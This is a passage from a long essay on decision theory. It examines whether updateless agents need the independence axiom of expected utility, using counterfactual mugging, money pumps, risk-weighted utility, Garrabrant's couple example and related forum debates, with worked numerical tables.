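This reply works only if the agent thinks its two choices are linked. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on heads but $5,000 on tails. Paying in both cases would net $9,900 on heads and $5,000 on tails, but someone who pays $100 might well refuse to pay $5,000. If the agent sees no link between the two choices, it refuses both requests and gets nothing. An updateless agent doesn't need to judge how similar its choices are, because it makes both when it chooses its policy. The two-sided game is therefore evidence against conditioning only when the agent also treats its choice on the other side as fixed.

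An agent that conditions might also pay in the original game because it is unsure whether it is real or simulated. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent, the agent that hears "tails" might be the simulation, and the real coin might have landed heads. According to LessWrong, an agent that takes this possibility into account can reach the updateless answer. Whether it does depends on how Omega makes its predictions and whether a simulated agent would care about the money the real one gets.

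Others would say that Omega rewards irrational people. Schwarz reports that decision theorists commonly accept that people can benefit from being irrational, and gives an example in which Stormy considers blackmailing Donald. If she does, his best response is to pay her, so she has a reason to go ahead. If she knew that he would expose her out of spite, however much it hurt him, she would leave him alone. Donald would be better off if he were disposed to expose her, but on the standard view it would still be irrational to do so once she had made her demand.

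The reply is consistent, but it is awkward for anyone who defends conditioning by pointing to sure losses. They must explain why doing worse in every case shows that the fixed prices are irrational but does not show that refusing Omega is. They could say that sure losses count only when payoffs depend on what the agent actually does, and not on what it would have done on other evidence. That restriction is reasonable, but the best policy matches conditioning in every case that meets it, so sure losses would give no reason to prefer an agent that conditions to an updateless one that maximises expected utility.

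The agent could instead treat the version of itself on the other side as a separate person. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Many decision theorists would not call either player irrational for betraying. But this reply resembles Christensen's argument against the sure-loss case for conditioning, in which he compared a person at two times to a couple who disagree about the rain.

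### The prior as a measure of caring

An updateless agent that sees the coin land tails still gives heads a weight of ½ when it chooses. Calling this weight a belief that heads is as likely as tails would be odd, because the agent knows the result. We can describe the agent's choices without treating the weight as a belief.

The agent ranks policies by a sum in which each probability appears only multiplied by a utility. Multiplying P(*w*) by a positive number *k*(*w*), which can differ between worlds, and dividing every utility in that world by the same number leaves the product P(*w*) · U(*w*, π) unchanged. If the new weights do not sum to 1, rescaling them so that they do multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, so the ranking does not change.

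In counterfactual mugging, for example, we supposed that the agent gave each side of the coin probability ½ and valued a dollar equally on both. Another agent might give heads probability 0.2 and tails 0.8, but value a dollar four times as much on heads. For this agent, paying is worth

0.2 × 4 × 10,000 − 0.8 × 100 = 7,920,

which is 1.6 times the original $4,950. It scores every policy at 1.6 times the first agent's figure, so the two agents make the same choices. Both would also pay exactly 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads, so their betting prices do not tell them apart. Reading a credence as a price assumes that a dollar is worth the same in every state.

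The problem also arises in ordinary expected utility theory. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*, a 2009 post by Schwarz, describes an objection that the economist Robert Aumann put to Leonard Savage, who had derived probabilities from preferences. Aumann pointed out that the value of $100 to a man may depend on whether his wife survives a dangerous operation. The usual remedy is to assume that some outcomes have the same value in every state, which fixes the probabilities. The agent's choices alone cannot confirm this extra assumption about its values.

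When an agent conditions on evidence, the weight it gives a world falls to zero once the evidence rules that world out. This is another reason to call its weights beliefs, since we do not usually stop caring about something just because we learn that it did not happen. An updateless agent's weights never respond to evidence in this way, so it is natural to read them as how much the agent cares about what happens in each world.

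Dai considers this reading in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). If probabilities measure how likely we are to be in each world, he sees no reason, before any observation, to think one more likely than another, but the weights cannot all be equal because equal weights on infinitely many worlds could not sum to 1. If every possible world exists and probabilities measure how real each one is, it seems arbitrary which worlds are more real. He also considers the view that all possible worlds are real and that probabilities represent how much he cares about each.

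On the caring reading, someone who pays Omega $100 after tails does so because they care just as much about the heads world, where their willingness to pay brings $10,000. Someone who cares only about the world they are in refuses, and neither person is mistaken about the coin. This reading also makes a prior harder to criticise. The record of past tosses is evidence against the belief that a fair coin will probably land heads, but it does not show that someone is wrong to care more about worlds where it lands heads.

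This reading also relies on adding up a separate value for each world. The agent that wants its manuscript to survive in at least one of two worlds has no fixed weight for either, because how much it cares about saving the manuscript in one depends on what happens in the other. Dai's general version of the rule therefore has no prior over worlds. It uses probabilities only for the agent's uncertainty about what would happen across all the worlds together if it chose a given output.

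## The view that without updating the case for expected utility fails

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky presents a staged Allais problem with a coin. After the coin lands, he tells readers that, having updated on the result, they now have a 90% chance of $5 million and a 10% chance of nothing. Garrabrant thinks the argument goes wrong at this step. He had it in mind when he wrote in a 2022 comment that every argument for utility has the agent stop caring about the worlds its observations rule out. In the same comment, he called expected utility maximisation itself a mistake.

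Garrabrant thinks expected utility theory is wrong even for ideal agents. His ideal is a reflectively stable agent, one that would not choose to change the way it makes decisions. An agent that conditions and then chooses afresh is not stable, because before Omega's coin toss it would sign a contract binding itself to pay on tails. Garrabrant is most confident that anyone who accepts the usual style of argument for independence should also accept the arguments for conditioning, and so become unstable. He would rather keep stability and give up independence.

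He overstates his claim when he says "every." The professor who pays to swap her contracts in a circle learns nothing between the swaps, so the argument for transitivity does not depend on her forgetting any worlds. But expected utility requires all four axioms, so losing the support for independence is enough for his conclusion.

Another contributor to the same discussion went further, arguing that an updateless agent has one prior, which permanently fixes the probability of every world. Its choice of policy determines only what happens in each world. Independence constrains preferences across lotteries with different probabilities, such as a sure million and an 11% chance of a million. If the agent's probabilities never change, it is unclear why its preferences under one set of probabilities should be consistent with its preferences under another.

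Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, argued that such an agent has nothing to be coherent with. Decisions can fit together or clash only if there are several of them, and an agent that picks one policy for its whole existence decides once. To ask whether its choice coheres with others, we would have to imagine someone striking most of the policies off its list after it had settled its preferences, and then ask what it would pick from the rest. That never happens to it. Garrabrant agreed, and said this made it odd to state updateless decision theory in terms of expected utility at all. (Nesov thinks coherence matters anyway, and counts its absence against updatelessness.)

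Nesov's argument undermines the case for transitivity as well as independence. An agent that chooses once needs a best policy, but not a consistent ranking of the others. It could prefer *X* to *Y*, *Y* to *Z* and *Z* to *X* without trouble, as long as it preferred some available policy *W* to all three.

### Why the pumps stop working

An agent of this kind can still avoid waste. Suppose that its ranking of policies respects dominance, so that whenever one policy dominates another, it ranks higher. Suppose also that the agent follows a policy that no available policy outranks. Then it never follows a dominated policy:

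1. Let π be the policy that the agent follows, and suppose that some available policy σ dominates it.
2. The ranking respects dominance, so σ ranks above π.
3. But no available policy ranks above π, so there can be no such σ.

The proof does not assume utilities, independence or even transitivity. It does assume that a best policy exists, which can be false when there are infinitely many policies. For example, if you may name any number and receive that many dollars, every policy is worse than some other. The proof also assumes that the agent knows which offers might come and carries out its policy when they do.

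The staged Allais pump has two swaps between *A* (a sure $1 million) and *B* (a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million), each costing one penny. The agent has three possible policies.

| Policy | Tickets 1–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the first swap | $1 million | $0 |
| Swap once, then keep *B* | *B* − 1¢ | −1¢ |
| Swap twice | $1 million − 2¢ | −1¢ |

The agent prefers an 11% chance of *B* to an 11% chance of *A* by more than a penny, so it pays a penny to swap once. If the ticket wins, it turns down the offer to change back, although it would have taken *A* if *A* and *B* had been its only options from the start, so it has spent a penny on something it wanted. Gustafsson's improved scheme, in which the agent starts with the chance of *B* and can pay the exploiter to leave, earns the exploiter nothing because the agent refuses to pay and then keeps *B*.

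The version with a fair coin, where paying for both swaps leaves the agent's overall chances unchanged, needs a slightly stronger condition. Swapping both times is not dominated, because it wins more on some tickets. We can rule it out by requiring that the agent's ranking depends only on the probability of each outcome, and that the agent prefers the cheaper of two policies with the same chances of the same prizes.

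### Two rankings that break independence

Commenters on *On The Independence Axiom* point to the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends a rule called risk-weighted expected utility as a standard for rational choice. Her agent starts from the worst possible result and adds the value of each improvement on it, weighted by a function *r* of the chance of doing at least that well. With nothing, $1 million and $5 million as the outcomes, and the utility of nothing set at 0, a lottery scores

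*r*(chance of at least $1 million) × *u*($1 million) + *r*(chance of $5 million) × [*u*($5 million) − *u*($1 million)].

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. An agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*² is more cautious and can have the preferences Allais described. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1 for this agent and $5 million has a utility of 2. In Allais's first choice, the sure million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.99² + 0.10², or 0.9901, so the agent takes the million. In his second choice, an 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.0121 and a 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.02, so the agent takes the chance of $5 million.

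If this agent chose afresh after the coin toss, it would pay for the swap whichever way the coin landed. If it instead ranks whole policies, it scores them as follows, ignoring the pennies.

| Policy | Chance of at least $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never swap | 55% | 5% | 0.3050 |
| Swap on heads only | 54.5% | 10% | 0.3070 |
| Swap on tails only | 55.5% | 0% | 0.3080 |
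| Always swap | 55% | 5% | 0.3050 |

It swaps on tails only, and gets a better lottery by its own lights for its two cents.

These scores also qualify the argument from the fixed prior. Swapping on heads raises the score if the agent does not swap on tails, and lowers it if the agent also swaps on tails. This violates independence, even though all four policies use the same prior. So we can still ask whether the agent's preferences satisfy the axiom when its prior is fixed. But the agent acts only on the best policy, so an exploiter cannot profit from how it ranks the others.

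An agent might have several priors instead of one, and judge each policy by its lowest expected value under any of them. This rule fits the preferences Ellsberg described, in which people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In his urn, a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow. Suppose the agent has two priors, one giving black a chance of 1/6 and yellow 1/2, and the other reversing these. With a $100 prize, a bet on red is worth $33.33 on either prior, while a bet on black is worth only $16.67 at worst. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth $66.67 on either prior, while a bet on "red or yellow" is worth only $50 at worst.

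Suppose a fair coin is tossed before a ball is drawn. On heads, the agent holds the bet on black and may pay two cents to change it to red. On tails, it holds "red or yellow" and may pay two cents to change it to "black or yellow". After the toss, it would want to make whichever change it was offered. Judged before the toss, never changing gives it exactly a one-in-two chance of winning under either prior, because if black is rarer, the bet on "red or yellow" becomes more likely to win by as much as the bet on black becomes less likely. Changing on both sides also gives a one-in-two chance, but costs two cents. Changing on only one side could leave it with a chance as low as 5 in 12. An updateless agent of this kind therefore keeps its original bets.

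This ranking respects dominance because each prior gives every colour a positive probability. If one of the priors ruled out a colour, a policy that did worse only on that colour might tie with a better one. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* mentions a related family of rules called variational preferences, in which an imagined opponent can shift the probabilities against the agent but incurs a larger penalty the further it shifts them.

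### A couple who remember what might have been

Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, where he hopes to help save the world. They will go if the offer comes, and otherwise they think they should move to Atlanta, because the plan as a whole was so good for Bob.

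Garrabrant does not give utilities, so these are only illustrative.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The couple ranks policies by multiplying Alice's expected utility by Bob's. A product is low when either number is low, so this rule favours policies that leave neither of them badly off. If they compare only the two cities, Boston scores 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and Atlanta scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.10. Including the possible job changes the calculation.

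| If there is no job offer | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 0.295 |
| Boston | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 | 0.184 |

Mixing in the same 80% chance of California reverses the couple's preference between the two cities, which independence forbids.

Suppose the job offer never comes, and someone offers to let the couple move to Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. They refuse, because they still give weight to the worlds where Bob is in California and so are content with Atlanta. If they now considered only the two cities, they would pay, and if they had already paid to make Atlanta their fallback, they would have paid twice for nothing. Garrabrant adds that the couple could reason as they do even if they had never discussed a fallback. If the job fell through overnight,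 they could ask what they would have agreed to in advance, and do that.

Critics of this example said that the couple could do better with insurance. Bob could promise to compensate Alice if they ended up in Boston, and both might prefer that to the risk of Atlanta. Garrabrant replied that he had picked such a large decision because compensation would not obviously work. Others denied that a couple has preferences in the way a person does. Garrabrant chose a couple to make the wish for fairness easy to see, but he thinks one person could sensibly treat their own competing desires the same way.

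A more serious problem is that the couple's ranking does not respect dominance. If the job offer comes, both policies lead to California. If it doesn't, one leads to Boston and the other to Atlanta, and the couple ranks Boston above Atlanta when each is certain. By their own ranking of cities, the policy with Boston as the fallback is never worse and sometimes better, yet they choose the one with Atlanta. The proof above therefore does not cover them. Buchak's agent, by contrast, can have Allais's preferences without ever choosing a policy that gives a worse prize than another policy in some states and a better one in none.

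The couple does respect a weaker condition. They never choose a policy when another is at least as good for both Alice and Bob in every state and better for one of them in some state that might happen, because the other policy would have a higher product. Falling back on Atlanta passes this test because Alice is better off there. The couple will also never pay a penny for a result they could have had free, so they are safe from the money pump. But a defender of the couple has to reject the principle that choosing a dominated option is irrational, at least when dominance is defined by the agent's ranking of sure outcomes. Garrabrant would presumably say that the couple made this ranking for a world without California, and that it no longer describes what they want. One could then dispute whether Atlanta after a lost job is a different outcome from Atlanta alone.

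The rule also makes the couple prefer some lotteries to every outcome they might produce, which an expected utility maximiser never does. California for certain scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 and Atlanta for certain scores 0.10, but the 80% chance of California with Atlanta as the fallback scores 0.295. The couple would score higher still by randomising even after the offer came, and turning it down about 29% of the time. Garrabrant accepts that his rule sometimes recommends randomising. Two people who find this a fair way to share a life may not mind, but it is harder to see why someone who has the job offer should decide at random whether to take it.

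### Two copies and three buttons

The idea that updateless agents might not need independence predates Garrabrant's comment. Wei Dai raised it in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* in 2009, shortly before he described updateless decision theory. Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when you are in the world, not about what the world is like. Independence seems reasonable when *p* is the chance that one world is real rather than another, since what would have happened in a world that isn't real need not affect what you want in the one that is. But two places in the same world are both real, and what happens in one can affect what you want in the other.

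In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works. Since the two of you are alike and will press the same button, you should press C.

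Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to be the one. If you both press A, or both press B, you succeed half the time. If you both press C, you always succeed. Yet from your perspective, C is a lottery that does what A does if you are the original, which has a probability of one half, and what B does otherwise. As with the couple, the lottery is better than either A or B.

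Dai himself describes a way out, which is to define outcomes for both copies together, such as "we both receive vaccine A" or "one of us receives each", instead of "I receive vaccine A". Pressing C then has the same outcome whichever copy you are. The only remaining uncertainty is which vaccine works, and the expected chances of success for A, B and C are ½, ½ and 1, so an ordinary expected utility maximiser presses C. This calculation does not use the probability that you are the original. The example is therefore a good reason not to attach utilities to what happens at a single location, but not a reason to stop maximising expected utility over whole worlds.

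Nesov replied that the same failure affects every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade with each other. The comments give the example of agent A in one possible world and agent B in another, where each world has a probability of one half. Suppose each agent can produce either one unit of what it values or three units of what the other values. Each can expect half a unit if both produce what they themselves value, and one and a half units if both produce what the other values. The best act in one world depends on what the agent in the other would do.

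This breaks separability, but the sum used to justify the trade is an expected utility. Similarly, in counterfactual mugging, refusing Omega is better than paying if we consider only tails, but paying is better across both sides of the coin. This does not violate independence, which applies only when the other branch is the same for both options. Here heads brings $10,000 to someone who would pay and nothing to someone who would refuse. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* makes the general point that an updateless agent can break independence in its choice of acts and still obey it in its choice of policy. An agent that gives up updating can therefore violate the axiom, but does not have to.

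Dai's view is still unsettled. When he described updateless decision theory in 2009, he used expected utility to handle the agent's uncertainty about mathematical facts, and he marked this as a placeholder. In a 2026 comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had found a replacement.

### Dropping the axiom in 2026

*On The Independence Axiom* compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians tried for two thousand years to prove that postulate from the others, until some dropped it and found other geometries that were just as consistent. The essay proposes treating decision theory the same way. It combines Garrabrant's argument with one from ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, and suggests that the most reflectively stable agents may be exactly those that violate independence. Garrabrant's argument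 does not support "exactly", because an updateless agent that maximises expected dollars satisfies independence and is just as stable.

Ergodicity economics starts from the difference between averaging a gamble over many people and following one person through many gambles. Take a bet that adds 50% to a person's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. On average, each round multiplies wealth by 1.05. But a win and a loss multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a person who starts with $100 and has 50 wins and 50 losses ends up with about 52 cents. The average over all possible sequences of 100 tosses is about $13,150, because a few very lucky sequences produce enormous fortunes.

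Peters and his colleagues recommend maximising the rate at which your wealth grows over time. This means maximising the expected logarithm of your wealth when gains and losses are proportional to wealth, and maximising expected wealth when they are fixed sums. The essay argues that an agent whose measure of value depends on its surroundings in this way violates independence, but that nobody can exploit it because it chooses one strategy for the whole course of play and keeps to it.

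Several readers doubted that this is a violation. One pointed out that someone with logarithmic utility would make the same choices in the proportional case and satisfies independence by construction. Such a person's strategy changes with the surroundings, but their preferences stay fixed. The essay's author answered that the choices differ when the sums are fixed. Someone with $100 who is offered an even chance of winning $60 or losing $50 should accept if they maximise expected wealth, but refuse if they maximise its logarithm. The reader replied that the choices are nearly the same for small bets, and that for large ones, risking half of what you own is a poor way to make it grow.

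Another objection is that keeping to a plan is not enough to support the claim about updating, because agents that obey independence also keep to their plans. For ergodicity economics to support that claim, the essay would need a case where its agent follows the plan even though it would choose differently if it considered the remaining options afresh, and it doesn't give one. A comment on *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* complains more broadly that most defences of the programme argue only against valuing money linearly, which expected utility theory never required. Economists are still arguing about this too. When Matthew Ford and John Kay criticised the programme, eleven authors replied that they had misunderstood it. In response, Ford and Kay's *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* maintains that the criticism still stands.

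One commenter asked whether agents that follow independence would end up with more of the resources in a free market of AI agents that make decisions in different ways. Another replied that it depends on how we count. If we count average resources, the agents that maximise that average will do best, more or less by definition. In the growing bet, for example, staking everything has the highest average but nearly always ends in ruin. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites work by Laibson and Yariv arguing that competitive markets protect people whose preferences do not fit expected utility. So competition may not eliminate such agents.

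The essay also cites the number of theories that drop independence as evidence that the axiom is too strong. Two of its examples, rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory, let people weight probabilities unevenly. But economists and psychologists proposed these theories mainly to describe how people choose, and people may choose badly. Buchak's theory is better evidence because she defends it as a standard of rationality.

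The essay's defence of Allais's preferences has a separate flaw. It says that a large safety net lets you take more risk, so your choice between a safe option and a risky one should depend on what else is in the lottery. This predicts that people will take more risk on tickets 1 to 11 when tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million than when they pay nothing. Most people do the opposite, choosing the safe option when tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million and the risky one when they pay nothing. The image of a net is also misleading, as another commenter noticed about a similar example, because if you draw ticket 7, you don't receive the million that ticket 50 would have paid.

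The defence that appeals to disappointment is better, and a commenter proposed testing it by giving the money to a charity and never telling the person who chooses the result. If people still chose as Allais described, disappointment could not be the reason. Nobody in the discussion knew of such a study, although one reader said they would make the same choices as before.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) formalizes the idea that what might have been can matter. It defines an outcome as the choice a person made together with what each option would have paid. Allais's preferences violate independence if outcomes include only the money received, but they can satisfy it if outcomes also include the choice and what the other options would have paid. Someone with these preferences cares about the option they turned down, not about the worlds that chance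 has ruled out. They could condition on everything they learn and still choose as Allais described.

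## The view that a policy should still maximise expected utility

Money pumps and Hammond's derivation both need an agent that makes a second choice. So does the defence in Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, which suggests that an agent that violates the axioms will make "patently bad choices" in problems with several stages. An agent that picks one policy and carries it out chooses only once, so any reason for it to maximise expected utility has to apply to a single choice among complete plans.

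### Only one world is actual

According to the HET Website's *The Early Debates*, Jacob Marschak proposed the independence axiom in 1950, and Paul Samuelson did so separately in 1952. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had not stated it in 1944, but Edmond Malinvaud showed in 1952 that their axioms already implied it. Critics soon objected that the axiom ruled out complementarity, in which having one good changes the value of another. For example, you might prefer coffee to tea if you have milk, but tea to coffee if you only have lemon. The critics thought one part of a lottery could affect the value of another part in the same way.

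Samuelson answered that you can drink coffee and milk together, but you never receive the parts of a lottery together, because if a coin lands heads you don't get the prize for tails. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), he had been a sceptic until 1950, when one sentence in a letter from Savage persuaded him. Savage wrote that "any sane preferer would prefer II to I" if action I never has a better consequence than action II, and II has a better one in some possible event.

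This argument does not require the agent to stop caring about anything. An updateless agent can agree that exactly one world is actual. It can also treat policies as the actions in Savage's framework, as a comment on *On expected utility, part 4* suggests.

But Savage's sentence has two readings. Recall *A*, a sure $1 million, and *B*, a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Suppose the agent gets one of them on tickets 1 to 11 and nothing on the rest. If *A* and *B* count as consequences, an agent that prefers *A* to *B* must also prefer an 11% chance of *A* to an 11% chance of *B*, as independence requires. If only final prizes count, the sentence does not determine which 11% chance the agent should prefer, because *B* pays more on ten of the tickets and less on the eleventh. On that reading it rules out only dominated policies, which Buchak's agent never chooses.

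The observation that one world is actual supports only the weaker reading. In the actual world the ticket has one number and the agent gets one prize, not a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. So the value of a million on ticket 11 should not depend on what ticket 7 would have paid. Buchak's agent can accept this and still let its overall risk determine how large a gain on the other tickets would make up for losing that million. How to weigh a gain in one possible world against a loss in another is a separate question.

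### A genie that chooses lookup tables

Benja Fallenstein argued for the independence axiom in 2012 in a setting that suits an updateless agent. She imagines a genie, an idealised AI, that considers every possible "giant lookup table", each of which is a policy, and picks the best one according to a formula you have written.

In one of her examples, Omega will toss a fair coin on Saturday, and you must decide now which way to bet. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet gets you $1. There is a 3% chance that Omega will be called away and will send you a book instead. You should bet on heads, because it is the better bet if Omega stays and your bet makes no difference if Omega leaves.

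Fallenstein compares this to the rule about evidence that an agent that conditions always satisfies, on which its present credence is the average of its possible later ones:

P(*H*) = P(*E*) · P(*H* given *E*) + P(not-*E*) · P(*H* given not-*E*).

She argues similarly that if one result of an experiment would make a plan look better than it does now, and the other would make it look no worse, you should already think better of the plan.

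Buchak's agent breaks this rule. In Allais's first choice, the version of the agent described earlier scored the sure million (*A*) at 1 and the gamble (*B*) at 0.9901. On tickets 1 to 11 alone, it would score *A* at 1 and *B* at 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65. On tickets 12 to 100 alone, it would score them equally, because both pay a million. So it slightly prefers *A* overall, although it would score *B* much higher on the first group of tickets and the same on the second.

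The analogy with evidence does reintroduce conditioning. The score of 1.65 is what *B* would get if tickets 1 to 11 were the only ones. An agent gets that score by learning that its ticket is in this range and ignoring the others. An updateless agent scores each policy once, over all the tickets, and never rescores it on only some of them. The rule about evidence also has a proof, since the credence in *H* is the sum of the credences in "*H* and *E*" and "*H* and not-*E*". A policy's score splits up in this way only if the agent averages, which is what Fallenstein wants to establish.

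Her formal axiom requires the genie's preferences between two full lotteries to match its preferences between the parts where they differ, and she assumes that the genie might face any such lotteries. The axiom does not mention learning or require conditioning, but we still need a reason for the preferences to match. Her better reason is that preferences should give a direction for steering the world, and a probability is not a feature of the world.

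*On The Independence Axiom* concedes too much to this view. It grants that independence is nearly trivial for the genie, and objects only that real agents live inside time and can't survey all possible histories at once. But an updateless agent also chooses among complete plans, so the concession undermines the essay's claim that such agents can do without the axiom. The essay compares plans to rows of a spreadsheet and says that an irrelevant column obviously shouldn't affect which row you pick. Alice and Bob pick whole rows, yet the California column changes which city they choose, even though it is the same in both rows.

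### Weights from undominated policies

The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem starts from dominance. The forum essay *Complete Class* describes the theorem as a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory than the usual arguments. Wald's decision rules are policies that specify an act for each thing a statistician might observe, so the statistician doesn't have to choose again after seeing the data.

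Suppose there are two possible states and four policies, with payoffs in utility.

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | Weight on state 1 that makes it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P* | 10 | 0 | 0.6 or more |
| *Q* | 0 | 10 | 0.4 or less |
| *R* | 6 | 6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| *S* | 4 | 4 | None |

If state 1 has weight *w*, then *P* scores 10*w* and *Q* scores 10(1 − *w*), and *R* is best when neither score is above 6. Since *R* dominates *S*, *S* can never be best. If *R* is removed, neither *P* nor *Q* dominates *S*, but *S* is still not best for any weights, because either *P* or *Q* always scores at least 5. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between *P* and *Q*, its expected payoff is 5 in each state, which beats *S* in both.

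The theorem says that, with finitely many states, any policy that nothing dominates, including random mixtures of policies, is best for some set of weights. The proof is geometric:

1. Plot each policy as a point with one coordinate for each state. Mixing two policies gives the points on the line between them, so the available points form a solid shape without dents.
2. If nothing dominates a policy, no available point is better than it in every state.
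3. A straight line, or a flat surface when there are more states, can therefore pass through the policy's point and separate the available points from the better ones.
4. The slope gives a weight for each state, and none is negative. By these weights, no available policy scores higher.

In the other direction, a policy that is best for weights that are all positive cannot be dominated.

The theorem also covers cases where the payoff in one world depends on what the agent would do in another. In counterfactual mugging, if we treat dollars as utilities, paying Omega is best when the weight on heads is above 1/101, and refusing is best when it is below that. The theorem allows both policies, but an agent that refuses must care very little about heads.

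However, the theorem assumes part of its conclusion if it is used to argue that everyone should maximise expected utility. The agent that tosses a coin between *P* and *Q* ends up with either 10 or 0. Saying that this is better than a certain 4 assumes that an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 5. An agent that considers only the worst possible result prefers the certain 4. The theorem therefore extends expected utility to states whose chances are unknown, but only for agents that already use it when the chances are known.

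The theorem also doesn't tie the weights to the agent's credences. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in state 1 but is cautious and picks *R*. By its credences, *P* has an expected utility of 9 and *R* has only 6. But nothing dominates *R*, and equal weights make it best. We could read the weights as how much the agent cares about each state, but then the theorem gives the agent no reason to follow its credences.

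The weights may also change with the menu. Picking *R* from the table requires a weight of at least 0.4 on state 1. An agent that compares options by their worst results picks (6, 6) over (10, 5), which requires a weight of at most 0.2 on that state. The theorem covers one menu at a time, so it does not rule this out unless we also require the agent to use the same weights for other menus.

### Many small gambles

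In *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, Armstrong (2009) relies on the number of gambles an agent will face instead of on dominance. He replaces independence with two conditions. The agent never prefers a gamble to getting its average for certain, and it values a gamble at close to its average when the standard deviation is small enough compared with that average. He then proves that an agent facing enough independent gambles must accept nearly all of them, provided their averages are above some positive amount and their standard deviations are below some limit. With *n* similar gambles, the total average grows in proportion to *n*, but the standard deviation of the total grows only in proportion to √*n*.

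A comment on the post describes a $1 bet on a fair coin that could win $2.50. An agent might refuse a single bet but accept fifty of them. Buchak's agent does this if it squares probabilities and its utility equals the number of dollars. It values a single bet at −1 + 3.5 × ¼, or −12.5 cents.

| Number of bets | Average total gain | Standard deviation | Value per bet to Buchak's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
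| 1 | $0.75 | $1.75 | −12.5¢ |
| 50 | $37.50 | $12.37 | 61¢ |
| 5,000 | $3,750 | $123.74 | 74¢ |

After fifty bets, the chance of being behind is about 0.13%. The philosopher Stefánsson notes that a large package of such bets can seem worth the risk even when a single bet does not.

Samuelson thought this reasoning was a fallacy. In *Risk and Uncertainty* he states the theorem that "no sequence is acceptable if each of its single plays is not acceptable". If you would refuse the bet at every level of wealth you might reach, you would refuse the 50th bet however the first 49 had gone. So you should prefer 49 bets to 50, then 48 to 49, and so on down to none. But at each step you judge the last bet after the earlier results are known, and independence is needed to apply that judgment before the first bet. Samuelson's theorem therefore applies to agents that maximise expected utility, but not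 to Buchak's agent, which values the 50 bets as one lottery.

Armstrong's argument suits an updateless agent, because such an agent considers all the gambles it expects to face together. But the gambles must be independent. If all fifty bets depend on the same coin toss, the agent wins $125 or loses $50, and the standard deviation is still 2.33 times the average. Many important choices, such as where to spend the rest of your life, also come up too rarely to average out. A commenter on Armstrong's post predicts that an agent of this kind will probably insure its health but not its household appliances, even though both kinds of insurance cost more than they return on average.

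Armstrong's theorem also requires gains to add together. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that gains often compound instead, as in the bet that raises wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. The standard deviation of the person's wealth is 0.43 times the average after one round and about 68 times the average after fifty, so the theorem does not apply.

We can partly repair this by using the logarithm of wealth as the utility. Each round then adds 0.405 or subtracts 0.511, so the results add up again, and the average change is negative. This is a good reason not to take the bet repeatedly, but the theorem does not require us to use the logarithm. Armstrong revised his post to say that we must choose the utility function in advance, because it determines which gambles count as narrow. For example, a nearly certain gamble, with a 99.999% chance of £1, has an expected utility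 of about −100,000 if £1 has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of minus ten billion.

### Putting the lost job into the outcome

One reply to Garrabrant's example of Alice and Bob is that "Atlanta after no job offer" is a different outcome from "Atlanta", so it can have a different utility. The couple can then maximise expected utility and still choose as they do.

Fallenstein uses the same idea for a parent who has one old car and two children. The parent does not mind which child gets the car, but would rather toss a coin than decide. This seems to violate independence, since the coin toss only mixes two equally good outcomes. Fallenstein answers that "I tossed a coin and my younger child got the car" is a different outcome from "I decided that my younger child would get the car". That seems right, because a coin toss is an event in the world that the parent might care about.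 Her test is whether the parent would be just as happy to ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them was better behaved, if both answers were equally likely.

Not getting a job offer is also an event in the world, but mentioning it is not enough to explain the couple's choices. We can vary the chance of California while keeping the same illustrative utilities as before.

| Chance of California | Product with Atlanta as fallback | Product with Boston as fallback | Couple falls back on |
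|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.108 | 0.121 | Boston |
| 80% | 0.295 | 0.184 | Atlanta |

They switch when the chance is about 2.8%. In both rows they use the fallback only when no offer has come. If the outcomes were just "Atlanta, no offer" and "Boston, no offer", the one with the higher utility would be the better fallback whatever the chance was. So the outcome must include the chance, as in "Atlanta, after missing out on an 80% chance of California".

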